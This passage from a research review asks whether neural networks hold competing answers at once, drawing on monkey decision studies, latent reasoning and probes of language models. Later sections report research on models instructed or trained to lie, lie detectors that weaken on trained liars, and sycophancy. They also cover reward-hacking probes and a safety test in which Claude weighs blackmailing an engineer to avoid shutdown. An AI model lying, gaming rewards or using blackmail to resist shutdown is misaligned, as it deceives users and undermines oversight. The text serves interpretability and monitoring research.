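*CALR* (2026) shows that this is a real possibility. Removing the thoughts of a model called RoT cut its accuracy from 43% to 1%, but replacing them with thoughts from a different problem left it at 42%. The model needed thoughts of the right kind, but it didn't matter which problem they came from. Similarly, *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that for each of four models that reason about images, replacing the thoughts with at least one kind of uninformative substitute left accuracy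 about the same. Swapping thoughts between graphs would be an easy way to check the models trained from scratch.

### What training may explain

Pretraining does little to prepare a model for mixtures, because every input is exactly one token and the model is trained to predict what follows it. Wu and colleagues suspect that this objective, together with the transformer's architecture, causes one token to dominate a mixture. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for the effect in Pythia-1B by feeding it equal mixtures of random tokens. The output was nearly as uncertain as possible at the start of pretraining and became steadily more confident as training went on. But any model becomes more confident as it learns to predict text, and a confident prediction from a mixture may not match the prediction from any one of its tokens. The experiment with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is more direct evidence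 that one token dominates.

A pretrained model may also have an easier way to solve the task. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer directly, reason in words, or reason in vectors, so that all three modes had the same training. On ProsQA, Coconut's vectors had no advantage over answering directly, and CODI's made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. If the network can find the answer while it reads the question, it doesn't need to learn to search using the vectors.

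Training from scratch on graphs can reward keeping several branches. After one thought, the model must predict the next node on the route before it has worked out which branch leads to the goal, so it does best by spreading its probability over several. Zhu and colleagues found that a model searched in a similar way when it was trained to predict a random node at the right distance. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives a mathematical account for a simplified two-layer transformer. A thought's attention favours edges that start at nodes the thought contains, and the strength of this effect stays bounded during training. If it grew without limit, small differences in weight between the nodes would probably give one branch nearly all the attention.

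But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained a small model to reason about the same graphs first in words and then with thoughts, and it still kept several candidates. Size alone doesn't explain the difference either, since a model with as many layers and dimensions as GPT-2 still depended on its thoughts when trained from scratch. Width seems to matter. Among models with about 15 million parameters, one with 2 layers and 768 dimensions solved 96% of the puzzles, while one with 12 layers and 320 dimensions solved 72% and barely used its thoughts. This fits the idea that each candidate needs its own direction.

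The pretrained models and those trained from scratch also differed in their puzzles, vocabulary and what they had to predict after each thought. A fairer comparison would train both on one-token nodes with the same targets. Experimenters could then remove one wrong neighbour from the first thought and check whether the nodes reached through it disappear from the second. In the example graph, they would subtract C and check whether E disappears while D remains.

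## Animals choosing between two actions

Neuroscientists were looking for parallel candidates in brains long before anyone could look for them in language models. A monkey that sees two targets, without knowing which one will bring a reward, could prepare both reaches, or it could prepare one and switch if necessary. It holds still during the wait either way, so researchers need evidence from its neurons to tell which it is doing.

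### Two reaches prepared at once

In *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (Cisek and Kalaska, 2005), monkeys saw two possible targets for a reach and, after a delay, a colour cue that identified the correct one. The study recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, an area that is active while an animal prepares a movement. Neurons there tend to fire most before reaches in one direction, their preferred direction. During the delay, 43% of the cells with a preferred direction fired if either target lay near that direction. The population therefore carried two directional signals, one for each reach. According to the review *Should I stay or should I go?*, the signal for the correct reach grew stronger after the cue and the other weakened.

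Both candidate actions thus seem readable in the same area at the same time. The later fall in one signal is weaker evidence that they compete, because the cue rules out one target and the brain could lower that target's signal whether or not the other is strong.

Cisek (2007) developed such findings into the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an action that the surroundings make possible, such as grasping a cup on a table. Cisek proposed that the brain works out how to perform several available actions while it is still collecting information to choose among them, and that both processes take place in the same sensorimotor areas. On the traditional view, the brain perceives, then decides, then plans the movement. In this hypothesis, cells that favour similar movements excite each other, cells that favour different ones inhibit each other, and signals from regions such as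 the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia influence which group wins. The choice is complete when one group wins, and because those cells already specify the movement, the animal can act quickly once the situation becomes clear.

Behaviour fits this idea but doesn't establish it. In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, people took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets than when there was only one, and they could stop the reach more easily. The paper explains this as competing plans weakening each other. However, a person who only partly prepared a single reach, because it might be the wrong one, would also start late and stop easily.

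### Evidence building up to a threshold

In the reaching task, a single cue determines the choice, but other tasks supply the evidence gradually, which lets researchers follow a choice as it forms. Roitman and Shadlen (2002), in *Response of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area*, showed monkeys a cloud of dots, some drifting together to one side and the rest moving at random. The monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two targets as soon as they were ready. On average, they took a little over 400 milliseconds when half the dots moved together and over 800 milliseconds when none did.

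The researchers recorded from 54 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps plan eye movements. The neurons' firing rates climbed while the monkey watched the motion, and climbed faster when the motion was clearer. Just before the monkey looked at the target that a neuron represents, that neuron fired at about the same rate for easy and hard displays. This suggests that the monkey chooses when activity reaches a threshold. Researchers call this accumulating quantity the "decision variable".

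Electrical stimulation provides some evidence that the brain uses this activity. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated a cluster of LIP cells, and the monkeys more often chose the target those cells represent. The method resembles steering and has the same limitation.

Usher and McClelland (2001), in *The time course of perceptual choice*, proposed a model in which the candidates build up and inhibit each other, the leaky competing accumulator. Bogacz, Usher and colleagues (2012), in *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice*, write it as

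$$dy_i = \left(-k\,y_i - w\sum_{j \neq i} y_j + I_i\right)dt + c\,dW_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the activity for action $i$, and $I_i$ is the average evidence for it. The leak $k$ makes activity fade, and $w$ sets how strongly each action inhibits the others. The last term adds random noise of size $c$. The model chooses the first action whose activity passes a threshold $Z$.

One of their example settings has two actions with $I_1 = 4.41$, $I_2 = 3$, $k = 7$, $w = 13$ and $Z = 0.4$, in time steps of 0.01. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the noise and don't let activity fall below zero. After the first step the activities are 0.0441 and 0.03. In the second step, action 1 gains

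$$0.01 \times (4.41 - 7 \times 0.0441 - 13 \times 0.03) \approx 0.037$$

and action 2 gains about 0.022. The run then continues as follows, with a second run for comparison in which the actions don't inhibit each other ($w = 0$):

| Step | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1, no inhibition | Action 2, no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.085 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.186 | 0.088 | 0.222 | 0.151 |
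| 10 | 0.258 | 0.072 | 0.325 | 0.221 |
| 15 | 0.343 | 0.015 | 0.418 | 0.284 |
| 19 | 0.414 | 0 | 0.471 | 0.321 |

With inhibition, activity for both actions rises at first. Activity for action 2 starts to fall after step 6, although the evidence for that action hasn't changed, and is at zero when action 1 passes the threshold at step 19. Without inhibition, action 1 passes the threshold by step 14, but activity for action 2 keeps growing and would also pass it at step 38.

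This model passes the strict test of competition. If we set $I_1$ to 0, action 2 rises past 0.4 and wins instead of declining, so action 1 must have been suppressing it.

Noise can change which action wins. In Bogacz and colleagues' simulations, the noise added to each activity has a standard deviation of 0.033 per step, more than twice the 0.014 gap that the evidence creates in the first step. When inhibition is stronger than the leak, as here, an early lead tends to grow, and early evidence counts more than late evidence. If noise puts action 2 ahead by more than 0.235, its lead tends to grow even though the evidence favours action 1. When inhibition equals the leak, all the evidence counts equally. If both are also strong, the model comes close to the statistically optimal procedure for choosing between two options, which is the fastest for any given error rate.

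A good fit to behaviour doesn't show that a brain contains this kind of inhibition. Bogacz and colleagues point out that a rival model is computationally equivalent for suitable settings. In that model, the evidence for one action directly inhibits the accumulator for the other, and the accumulators never interact. Different wiring can therefore produce the same gap between the two actions, much as raising one answer's logit or lowering the other's can produce the same logit difference.

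### One plan at a time?

Cisek and Kalaska recorded their cells with single electrodes, so they had to average many trials to get a clear signal. If the monkey planned a left reach on some trials and a right reach on others, the average would contain both plans. They had anticipated this averaging problem and ran a control analysis for it, but Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) showed in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* that the control can fail.

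The control compares a neuron's activity when one of the two targets lies in its preferred direction with its typical activity when both targets lie at right angles to that direction. The neuron should be above this typical level nearly all the time if the monkey always prepares both reaches, and about half the time if it prepares one at random. But the control can wrongly indicate two plans if the monkey nearly always starts by planning the same reach, such as the rightward one. Neurons that prefer rightward reaches will then be active on most trials, whichever target turns out to be correct. Neurons that prefer leftward reaches will be quiet, and the control probably excludes most of them, because it keeps only neurons that respond most to the pair of targets along their preferred direction. The remaining neurons look as if the monkey had prepared both reaches. Dekleva and colleagues found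 this error when they simulated a monkey that had such a habit and never held more than one plan at a time.

To avoid averaging, Dekleva and colleagues recorded more than 100 neurons at once in two monkeys. On some trials, two opposite targets appeared, disappeared briefly, and then one came back as the cue. Other trials had only one target and showed what activity looks like for a single plan. For each moment of a two-target trial, they measured how close the population's activity was to its usual state for each of the two reaches. They turned the two distances into an index from 0, for a single plan, to 1, for two equally strong plans.

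| Activity before the cue | Index above 0.2, monkey C | Index above 0.2, monkey M |
|---|---|---|
| One target shown | 3% | 1% |
| Two targets shown | 6% | 3% |
| Simulations with two plans at once | 84% | 87% |

The simulations matter most here because, without them, the low figures for real trials could mean that the method could not detect two plans. When Dekleva and colleagues averaged the same recordings in the traditional way, the recordings did appear to show two plans, so the monkeys' data weren't unusual in that respect.

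The monkeys also tended to plan towards a favoured target in each pair, doing so 75% of the time on average, and this habit invalidates the control. In one session, 88% of the activity before the cue in left–right trials indicated a right reach. When the monkey could choose freely in that session, without a cue, it went right 11 times out of 16. Even after a cue, the monkeys went to the wrong target in 16% and 27% of trials, and in more than 90% of these errors they had either kept their first plan or gone back to it.

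This is strong evidence against two plans in these monkeys, but the conclusion may not apply to Cisek and Kalaska's. Dekleva and colleagues note that their task was easier, because the monkeys had nothing to memorise and plenty of time. In the earlier task, the monkeys had to remember which colour had appeared where until the cue came. They may have prepared both reaches because this helped, or the two signals may partly have been a memory of the targets. Long training may also lead the premotor cortex to hold two plans. Finally, the index can only detect two plans that resemble those for single targets, so it could miss a pair of possible reaches that the brain stores in a different format, just as the logit lens can miss an answer that doesn't yet lie along its output direction.

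Other recordings suggest that a monkey can change its plan, or have no clear plan for a while. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* tracked individual free choices from the activity of populations of premotor and motor neurons. Most choices were quick and steady, but in some trials the activity indicated first one reach and then the other, and in some it took a while to indicate either. Averaging over all the trials would make it look as if each one had weak support for both reaches.

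The dispute has continued. *Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* favours parallel planning in people but acknowledges credible evidence against it. Its brain scans are also far too slow to distinguish two simultaneous plans from single plans in quick succession.

### Steps, ramps and alternation

Averaging can also make a sudden decision look gradual. Suppose that on each trial a neuron jumps from 20 to 60 spikes per second at a random moment between 200 and 600 milliseconds. Its average rate over many trials rises smoothly, reaching 30 at 300 milliseconds and 40 at 400, although the neuron never fires at those rates on any single trial.

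Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, argued that the LIP ramps arise from discrete steps on single trials. They fitted a ramp model and a step model to the activity of single neurons, and the step model described most of them better. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) rejected this conclusion and defended gradual accumulation. The dispute matters for parallel candidates because gradual accumulation leaves a period when neither option has won, while a neuron that jumps may show only the result.

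Recordings from many neurons at once now support gradual accumulation. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded from up to 203 LIP neurons while two monkeys judged moving dots. They reduced the population's activity to one number at each moment. On single trials this number wandered up and down and spread out over time, as noisy accumulation predicts. It also predicted the monkey's choice and reaction time. Its value at 550 milliseconds accounted for much of what earlier values could predict, as expected if later activity contains the earlier evidence plus whatever has arrived since.

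The result doesn't quite exclude steps in individual neurons. If each neuron jumped at a different time, the sum over 200 of them could still change gradually, because averaging over neurons smooths out jumps just as averaging over trials does. However, a newer paper, *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, fitted a model to the spikes of premotor neurons recorded while monkeys judged the main colour of a checkerboard. It found that neurons with very different firing patterns followed the same decision variable.

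A single decision variable makes it harder to say whether the brain holds two candidates, because the variable could represent only how far left is ahead of right, with no separate activity for either. Steinemann and colleagues model the choice as a race between two accumulators, one for each direction, but the evidence for one direction has a correlation of −0.71 with the evidence for the other, so about half the variation in one is predictable from the other. But firing just before the monkey chose the other target still depended on how clear the motion was, which fits a race better than a single quantity with a fixed limit at each end.

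The single number may also be partly a product of the task. When a monkey reports its choice with one eye movement, the movement shows both what it decided and when. So, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, trained monkeys to look at a neutral target once they had decided and to indicate the direction only later. LIP then represented the end of the decision and its content separately. (Language models seem to make a comparable distinction in multiple-choice tests, between the chosen option and its letter.)

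Recordings from rats suggest that the brain can represent candidate actions in turn rather than in parallel. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Johnson and Redish (2007) decoded the position these cells represented while rats paused at a fork in a maze. At times the decoded position moved ahead of the animal, first down one arm and then down the other. Kay and colleagues (2020) found that the representation could also alternate regularly in moving rats. Activity in the hippocampus rises and falls about eight times a second, and the cells could represent the left path in one cycle and the right path in the next.

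Each cycle lasts about 125 milliseconds. A researcher who counts spikes in 250-millisecond windows would find both paths in every window, even on a single trial, and could conclude that the rat represents them together. Single-trial analysis therefore needs short time windows to distinguish alternation from simultaneous representation. The premotor studies have a similar problem, since Dekleva and colleagues smoothed their firing rates with a filter whose standard deviation was 150 milliseconds. But smoothing should make rapid alternation look like two simultaneous plans, so it can't explain why they found only one.

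### From neurons to layers

A transformer's layers differ from successive moments in an animal's decision. A brain uses the same neurons and connections from one moment to the next, and the accumulator equation has the same $k$ and $w$ at every step. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights and runs once per token, so layer 20 can do something quite different from layer 19. A score for Olympia or Seattle that rises across layers may therefore reflect different lookups that happen to favour the same word, rather than one process accumulating support for it. The residual stream also doesn't leak, because whatever a layer writes stays in the sum.

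A transformer also can't take longer over a hard choice, except by writing more tokens. Roitman and Shadlen's monkeys took about twice as long when the dots gave no information, while a 32-layer model runs 32 layers for every token. No threshold ends the process, so the settling point is only a description researchers add afterwards. A closer parallel is the version of the accumulator task in which a signal tells the animal to answer at once. In Bogacz and colleagues' model of this version, the animal chooses whichever action is ahead when the signal comes.

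The source of randomness also differs. In the accumulator, noise inside the network can determine the choice, and a monkey's neural activity can be used to predict its choice on each of two trials with the same display. A transformer normally produces the same activity every time it reads the same prompt, and the random draw happens outside the network, so the activity can't show why Seattle was drawn on one occasion. A single trial therefore corresponds to a single prompt, and sampling another output doesn't give a second trial for that token.

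The heads that lower copied words in GPT-2 small are a poor match for mutual inhibition. In the accumulator, each active action weakens the other, and both effects happen at the same time. L10H7 responds to a prediction of "London" by lowering "London" itself. This is closer to the leak term $-k\,y_i$, which grows with an action's own activity, than to the inhibition term $-w\,y_j$. With mutual inhibition, a strong "Warsaw" would lower "London" and vice versa. A transformer could learn something like this over several layers, but it would have to learn it again in each one. The recurrent Sokoban network, which reuses its layers, is a much better match for the brain.

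Single-trial analysis applies well to transformers, and is easier in them than in monkeys. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that it is hard to record simultaneously from many LIP neurons that prefer the same location, because neighbouring neurons often prefer different ones. An experimenter can save every number a language model computes for one prompt, with no measurement noise, so there is little reason to average across prompts before looking for two answers.

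One-target trials and simulations can also be adapted to language models. For the Washington prompt, an experimenter could collect activity vectors from prompts where only Olympia is plausible and from others where only Seattle is. Combining a vector from each set would simulate a model that holds both answers, while choosing one at random for each prompt would simulate a model that holds a single answer. The method's result on the real prompt means little unless it can tell these two simulations apart. If it can, the experimenter can plot each real prompt by its separate scores for the two cities. A prompt with one answer will lie near one of the axes, and a prompt with two will lie between them, as the point (3.0, 2.6) does in the worked example.

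Dekleva and colleagues observed their monkeys' plans without changing them, but experiments on transformers can also change the language model's activity. For a single prompt, an experimenter can remove the part that represents Seattle, leave the rest unchanged, and run the same decision again.

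## A model told to lie

When a prompt tells a model to lie about the capital of Australia, both Canberra and a false answer such as Sydney are candidates. The prompt contains no false statement to copy, so the model probably needs some information about the true answer, if only to avoid giving it by accident.

### Lies and mistakes

A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model gives the right one in other conditions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the prompt tells the model to deceive and the model gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. If the model gives the same wrong answer without being told to lie, it has made a mistake, and its activity may not contain the true answer at all.

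This definition leaves out the intention to deceive, which some definitions of lying require. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) points out that it isn't clear what such an intention would mean for a language model. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the model still treats Canberra as the capital while it answers "Sydney". *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) warns that some prompts, such as requests for role-play, may lead a model to adopt the false belief. Researchers therefore have to test whether the model still carries the true answer while it lies.

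### From "Canberra" to "Melbourne"

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. They asked for a one-word answer and continued, "Tell a lie or deceive the user. What is the capital of Australia?" In a chat model, a few fixed tokens come between the question and the reply, marking the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Huan and colleagues call them dummy tokens because they have no content of their own. The logit lens gave different cities at different tokens:

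1. At the question mark, "Canberra" ranks first in the late layers, with most of the probability on a few tokens.
2. At the marker that opens the heading of the model's turn, the leading tokens include "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth", with the probability more spread out.
3. At the last token before the reply, "Melbourne" ranks first, and the model outputs it.

At the first two positions, the last layer replaces the city with the next fixed token, which is what actually follows in the text.

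The plot shows only the top token at each layer and position, so the apparent move from truth to lies may not mean that the model dropped the truth. The plot would look the same if "Canberra" were a close second to "Melbourne" at the end. It is also weak evidence that "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth" were strong candidates together. Where they appeared, the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was about 6. Three answers that shared all the probability could reach at most 1.6 bits, so much of the probability must have been on other tokens. These early answers are not specific to lying, since Huan and colleagues also saw them in truthful runs.

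### Turning the lie back into the truth

To find out which parts of the network produce the lie, Huan and colleagues set the output of the MLP blocks at the dummy tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 prompts. Zeroing these outputs within layers 1 to 15 often made the model give the true answer despite the instruction to lie. It had much less effect when the prompt asked for the truth. They also blocked attention between chosen tokens to work out roughly when information moves between them. Information about the subject ("Australia") reaches the dummy tokens around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reaches them around layers 11 and 12. The result reaches the last token around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

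Much of the lying depends on a few attention heads. Huan and colleagues looked for the head that reduced lying most when silenced, then for the best second head to silence along with it, and so on. They used questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Silencing 12 of the 1,024 heads brought the rate of wrong answers down to about its normal level. When told to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, a model described him as a cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads silenced it described him as the founder of Amazon.

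These heads are necessary for the lie, but removing them doesn't show that "Canberra" was a losing candidate in the ordinary lying run. If the heads carry the instruction to lie, then without them the model is answering a normal question and can look up the capital as usual.

The "Canberra" that the lens finds at the question mark may not affect the lie either. Attention in layer 13 can only read what earlier tokens contained before that layer, but "Canberra" appears at the question mark in late layers. The true answer could still affect the lie if earlier layers store it in a format that the lens can't read. To test this, one could use a probe to find the direction for "Canberra" and remove it at the dummy tokens, while leaving the instruction to lie intact. If the network uses the true answer to avoid giving it, the model should then answer "Canberra" more often.

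Other studies disagree about when the lie is determined. In true-or-false questions, *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) found that layers before 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the answer's logit difference, while layers 45 to 75 contributed most of it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) predicted the model's upcoming answer from its middle layers, most accurately around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. It inferred that later layers flip a true answer into a false one. However, the probes were trained to predict the model's output, so their success in the middle layers is better evidence that the lie was already determined there, and the later layers may only turn it into output.

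### Truth and lie in the same vector

Probes trained to detect the correct answer rather than the model's output are better evidence that the two answers are present together. In an early study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". When checking addition, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

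They trained probes on Alice's examples, where the truth and the model's answer agree, and applied them to Bob's, where the two can differ. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between a weak and a strong reference probe each one recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{ceil}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{floor}}}$$

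On questions harder than any in its training, the best kind of probe scored 0.79 in the middle layers. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained on Bob's false answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from one trained on the truth in Alice's examples, so the best kind of probe recovered about three-quarters of the gap. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those in its training.

In later layers, probes trained on Alice's examples sometimes tracked Bob's answer instead of the truth. But when Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on Bob's examples with the correct labels, it could still recover the truth from the last layer almost as well as from Alice's examples (0.862 against 0.867). Not all of Bob's errors are lies, because some prompts ask whether Bob thinks a city is the capital, and "yes" can accurately report his mistake.

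In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) uses a simple game to explain how a probe can seem to stop detecting the truth. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial. After training with rewards, a Gemma-2-9B model gave rivals the false value on every trial tested.

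A probe trained only on ally trials scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned to read either. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of trial, it scored 1.000 on the last-layer vector at the token where the model answers. The false answer must also be readable there, because the output comes from that vector. The truth and the lie are therefore present together, and this isn't an effect of averaging, because the probe ranked all the rival trials correctly.

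The probe also can't have found the truth just by ruling out the false answer. That would have required reversing the answer for rivals but not for allies, which no linear probe can do from the answer and the listener's role alone.

The main weakness is that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input that the model has kept, as it might for any other word in the prompt. When the model had to infer the value, none of the versions tested lied reliably. Jayabahu also didn't test whether the network uses the true value while it lies, so the result shows only that the value can be read from the network, not that the network uses it or that it competes with the false answer.

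### Tests on larger models

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) mainly studies sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake, in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The attention heads that respond most strongly to a user's wrong answer are largely the ones that respond to false statements in general. They also overlap with the heads most involved when a model is told to lie. In Llama-3.3-70B, the top 72 heads for sycophancy and the top 72 for instructed lying have 26 in common, compared with about one expected by chance.

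Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with wrong answers from 28% to 81%, but hardly changed the model's accuracy in judging statements. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing the direction linked to sycophancy raised agreement by 27 percentage points, from 3.5%. Pandey concludes that the models detect the error but still agree. In Qwen3-8B, however, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 percentage points.

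A signal that "Sydney" is wrong also needn't contain "Canberra", because a model could reject a false answer without having a true one to replace it. These heads are therefore evidence about one candidate and not necessarily two.

In the largest comparison, Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On models that the researchers had trained to lie, the median accuracies of the three detectors that used activations or answer probabilities fell from 81–85% to 50–65%. These figures weight lies and honest answers equally, so guessing would give 50%.

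These detectors can flag an answer as a lie, but they can't identify the true answer. They may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than a true answer that the model represents but doesn't output. *Representations in Motion* (2026) found that when a model failed to lie as instructed, its activity along one direction still resembled that of successful lies, while its activity along another resembled that of honest answers.

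### Recognising an answer and holding one

A model can also give a wrong answer without any instruction to lie, even though its activity favours the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer $a$ with each incorrect answer $\tilde a$ and counting how often a scoring method $S$ puts the correct one higher:

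$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question and $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activity after it has read the question and the answer. The model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than any external score.

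One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma-2-9B usually answered "BMW":

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

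Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them ranks three pairs correctly, so $K$ is 3/8. Asking the model whether each answer is correct ranks five pairs correctly, and the probe ranks all eight correctly.

Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples.

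Some apparent hidden knowledge comes from a badly placed threshold. In one example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a model always answered "yes" when asked whether something was valid, but its scores for "yes" and "no" still separated valid cases from invalid ones. Moving the threshold raised its accuracy to 81% without any access to the model's internal activity. The threshold doesn't affect $K$, which depends only on the order of the answers to a question. But part of the probe's lead may come from its training on labelled answers to other questions, which the external scores didn't have.

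The larger problem for finding parallel candidates is that the probe reads the activity only after "Volvo Buses" is in the input. A high rank shows that the network can recognise the right answer when the input contains it, but not that "Volvo Buses" was anywhere in the activity when the model had read only the question. Ruscio and Thompson use a stricter test, giving the model only the first token of the answer and requiring it to produce the rest. As a control, they also give it the first tokens of wrong answers.

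*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that seemingly hidden knowledge may be a fact that the model can recall only in some contexts. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 25–33% when they couldn't reason first. In such cases the network may never have retrieved the right answer as a candidate.

### Knowing which answer to look for

In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, the models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing whichever of the 1,000 sampled answers the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the true answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%. More than three-quarters of the total gain therefore came from adding answers the researchers already knew.

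*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) builds this requirement into its method, which copies a police technique. An examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives the model a question with several options and scores the activity at the last token of each option along a direction that separates right options from wrong ones. When eight models were told to conceal the answer, the concealed option scored highest 70–87% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The rate was 28–40% on questions that the models couldn't answer, and training that removed the knowledge lowered it to about the same level, so the method can help to tell a lie from a mistake.

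The models also seem to use this signal, though the effect is modest. Adding the direction to a wrong option made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. But like the option scores in multiple-choice tests, the two answers are at separate tokens, not in one vector.

For questions without answer options, Dingeto makes a list from the model's own answers, sampled both when the model is concealing the truth and when a prompt or trigger gets it to cooperate. This method doesn't require anyone to know the truth in advance, but the model has to produce it at least once. The list would miss answers like those that never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples.

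The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so it needs no list. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, used it to help find a secret word that they had trained a model to describe but never state, but they knew there was a single word to find. In the Australian example, the lens returns Canberra, New York, Sydney, Perth and Melbourne, and nothing in its output marks which is true. Only someone who already knows the capital can tell that the model left the true answer, "Canberra", unstated and that "Sydney" is a lie it didn't use.

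## Unspoken intentions: what a losing candidate can reveal

When a model lies about Australia's capital, the examiner usually knows the answer it is hiding. Someone monitoring a model for harmful intentions doesn't know whether it has any, and if it does, nobody can supply a list of options that includes them.

A losing candidate could still be a warning sign. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a safety test in which Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him. If blackmail was a close second, a slightly different prompt or another random draw might lead the model to choose it.

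The hopeful argument goes like this:

1. A model that weighs a harmful action represents that action in its activity.
2. The representation lasts until late in the computation, even if the model does something else.
3. A tool can read it without knowing in advance what to look for.
4. A monitor can therefore see what the model nearly did.

### Harmful words without harmful plans

The test prompt describes an affair and a threatened shutdown, so any model that understands it may well represent blackmail, including one that would never commit it. A model may also need to recognise blackmail in order to refuse to help with it. One control is to have the model summarise Kyle's story instead of acting in it. If "blackmail" is just as readable during the summary, the reading reflects the story's topic rather than an intention to blackmail.

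Monitoring tools can confuse the two. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire looked for signs that a model was getting a high score by a shortcut its developers didn't want, such as copying an answer key. The researchers found a direction in the model's activity by comparing averages over simple code examples, and their probes caught cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning missed. One of the internet texts that activated the direction most strongly was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. This is good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure in general, not a quirk of the code examples. But the direction could also activate when a model is only reading about cheating.

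A harmful word can compete for the output without the model intending harm. "Blackmail" might score highly because the model has just written "I won't resort to". An intention, in the ordinary sense, influences many steps and adapts to obstacles. A model that intended to blackmail Kyle would look for his email address, keep the evidence, and try another channel if the first failed. To show that a representation plays this role, an experimenter would have to remove it and check whether the model also stops looking for the address.

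### A range of characters

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, question whether a model has a fixed intention to find. They focus on base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. The training text contains a vast number of characters, from novels, screenplays and news reports. On their account, a model doesn't commit to one of them at the start of a conversation. It generates a distribution over characters that fit the text so far, which narrows as the conversation goes on. They call this a "superposition" but leave open whether the network represents the characters explicitly, so the word doesn't imply several vectors added together.

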